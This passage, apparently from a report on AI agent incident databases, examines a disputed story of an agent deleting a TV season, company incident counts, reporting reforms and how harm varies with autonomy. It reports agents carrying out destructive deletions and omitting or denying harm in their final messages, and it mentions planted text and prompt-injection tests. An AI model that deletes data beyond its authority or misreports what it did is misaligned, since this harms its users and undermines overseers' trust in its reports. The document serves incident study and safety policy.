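One of the two contradicted records concerns the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a celebrity reality show. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the entire edited season about a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the claim that the production company had given an agent access to the server holding the finished material, and that the agent had erased hundreds of days of work beyond recovery. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

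The story spread quickly and was reported with varying care. The headline above Örn's article stated as fact that an AI agent had deleted the season, while Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) posed it as a question. Two days later, Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (2026) reported that TV4 attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup. The show needed a full re-edit, and its premiere moved to 2027. By 19 October, the trade press was running headlines such as Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026).

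TV4's account is more credible than the original claim about AI. It comes from a named company that had investigated, and it reflects poorly on the company's own side, whereas the original claim came from anonymous sources. Some doubt remains because "human error" can include giving an agent too much access, as in Amazon's dispute over Kiro. But C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* reports that the broadcaster specifically denied that a rogue agent had deleted the final cut. A database should therefore keep the entry and mark the AI claim as contradicted, so that people who remember the first headline can find the correction.

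The case is also a warning to investigators, because stories of agents deleting things were familiar by October 2026 and made another one easy to believe. Since the backup had failed, the deletion would have led to a lost season whether a person or an agent did it.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September 2026 Axios published *Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. That figure is many times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database and about a hundred times the few hundred in the catalogues of agent incidents. Many of the companies' incidents were test runs in which no harm is known to have occurred. The public databases mostly contain events outside the laboratory that somebody considered harmful enough to write about. The difference in counts therefore doesn't establish that the public sees only a tiny part of the harm.

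Incident totals depend heavily on the unit counted. The events in AISI's July tests could count as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident report. Anthropic could count the 141,006 test runs it reviewed or the three incidents it found in them.

Dividing the public total by the companies' total would therefore produce a meaningless percentage. The Axios figure does show that AI companies hold a lot of material that outsiders cannot examine, perhaps including many of the near misses that the public databases lack. Companies have released a little of this material. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published reports on its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 that companies shared anonymously. The last two show that companies will sometimes share a case if they can stay anonymous.

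To make the two kinds of number comparable, companies would have to publish four totals together: how many runs they reviewed, how many they flagged, how many involved an unauthorised action, and how many affected somebody outside the company. They could do this without revealing how an agent got past a safeguard.

### Four ways to improve the record

Staged reports, in which later versions correct the first, would help with errors like those in the PocketOS and Replit entries. But somebody has to ask for the later versions, and companies have little reason to volunteer them once the press has lost interest. In a database that relies heavily on one editor, that editor would have less time for new cases if they returned to every old one. It would take less work to give each record a status, such as "disputed" or "corrected", and the date it was last checked.

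Confidential reporting is the most promising way to collect near misses. In American aviation, pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA staff can call the reporter with questions before removing names from the report. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Under a similar system for AI, an engineer who stopped an agent seconds before a deletion could describe the credential and command involved without risking their job.

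Such a system would need money, legal protection and an operator that AI companies trust. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few developers of leading models. A report about "a large developer's unreleased research model" might immediately identify the company. The reports also would not show how often incidents occur. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA says its own reports cannot show this or reveal a stable trend.

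In a 2024 paper for CSET, Dixon and Frase proposed mixed reporting, in which companies must report certain incidents and anybody else, including the public, can report voluntarily. Mandatory reports would cover cases that companies would prefer to hide, and voluntary ones would catch harms that no rule anticipated. The drawbacks are duplicated reports and uneven quality. Almost a fifth of the Agent Incident Registry's candidates were duplicates even without a public hotline, and Sidhu and colleagues find little work on how to help people with limited technical knowledge write a useful report.

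Chan and colleagues suggested in January 2025 that agents could report incidents themselves. An agent is present at every incident it causes, and it could file a report at any hour with the exact command attached. But agents often omit or deny harm in their final messages, so a missing report would not show that no harm occurred. Planted text could also make an agent file false reports, and an accurate report might include a customer's private data. A safer approach would be for the scaffolding to draft a report when a measurable event occurs, such as a database losing half its rows, and for a person to review the draft before it leaves the company.

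Of these, confidential reporting would probably add the most, because it would supply facts that no public source now contains. Staged reports and mixed channels mainly improve the handling of incidents that would have come to light anyway. The law should still require companies to report serious harm, since a company facing a lawsuit is unlikely to volunteer its logs.

### Using the databases now

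The databases are most useful as lists of hazards to look for. Suppose a company plans to let an agent manage its cloud systems. It would find the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents and the dispute over Kiro, and could use them to write questions about its own setup. Does the agent have the current state file? Can its key delete the backups? Does a destructive command need a second person's approval? One well-documented case is enough to justify each question, even though nobody knows how common such incidents are.

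Before relying on a case, the company should find the most detailed source and look for later corrections. Each database has gaps, so the company should also search more than one and compare dates and names to avoid counting an event twice.

Comparisons between groups require more caution. In the Agent Incident Registry, fully autonomous agents seem far more dangerous than assistants that act only when a user asks, but the difference almost disappears without researchers' demonstrations and reports of security flaws, which rarely involve real harm.

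| How independently the agent acted | Harm in all records | Harm in real attacks and failures only |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 |
| Approval needed for important actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 |

Demonstrations and reported flaws make up 76 of the 83 records for assistants but only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. The 8% and 54% therefore mostly reflect what researchers chose to study. The right-hand column doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless either, because attacks and failures usually become public when they have done damage. These records can't establish whether autonomy increases the risk, though it may well do so.

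Databases can also show what a safety test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every case involves prompt injection, so an agent could pass them all and still make the kind of mistake that caused the 92 failures in the registry that involved no attacker. A company that uses such a test should add cases with a mislabelled folder, an old state file or a key that grants too much access.

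A company has to use its own records to calculate rates, because it knows how many tasks its agents have run. If its permission system blocked 6 deletions of live data in 12,000 tasks last quarter and 15 in 10,000 tasks this quarter, the rate has tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5 per thousand. If the company counted the same way in both quarters, the increase is a good reason to investigate before a deletion succeeds.
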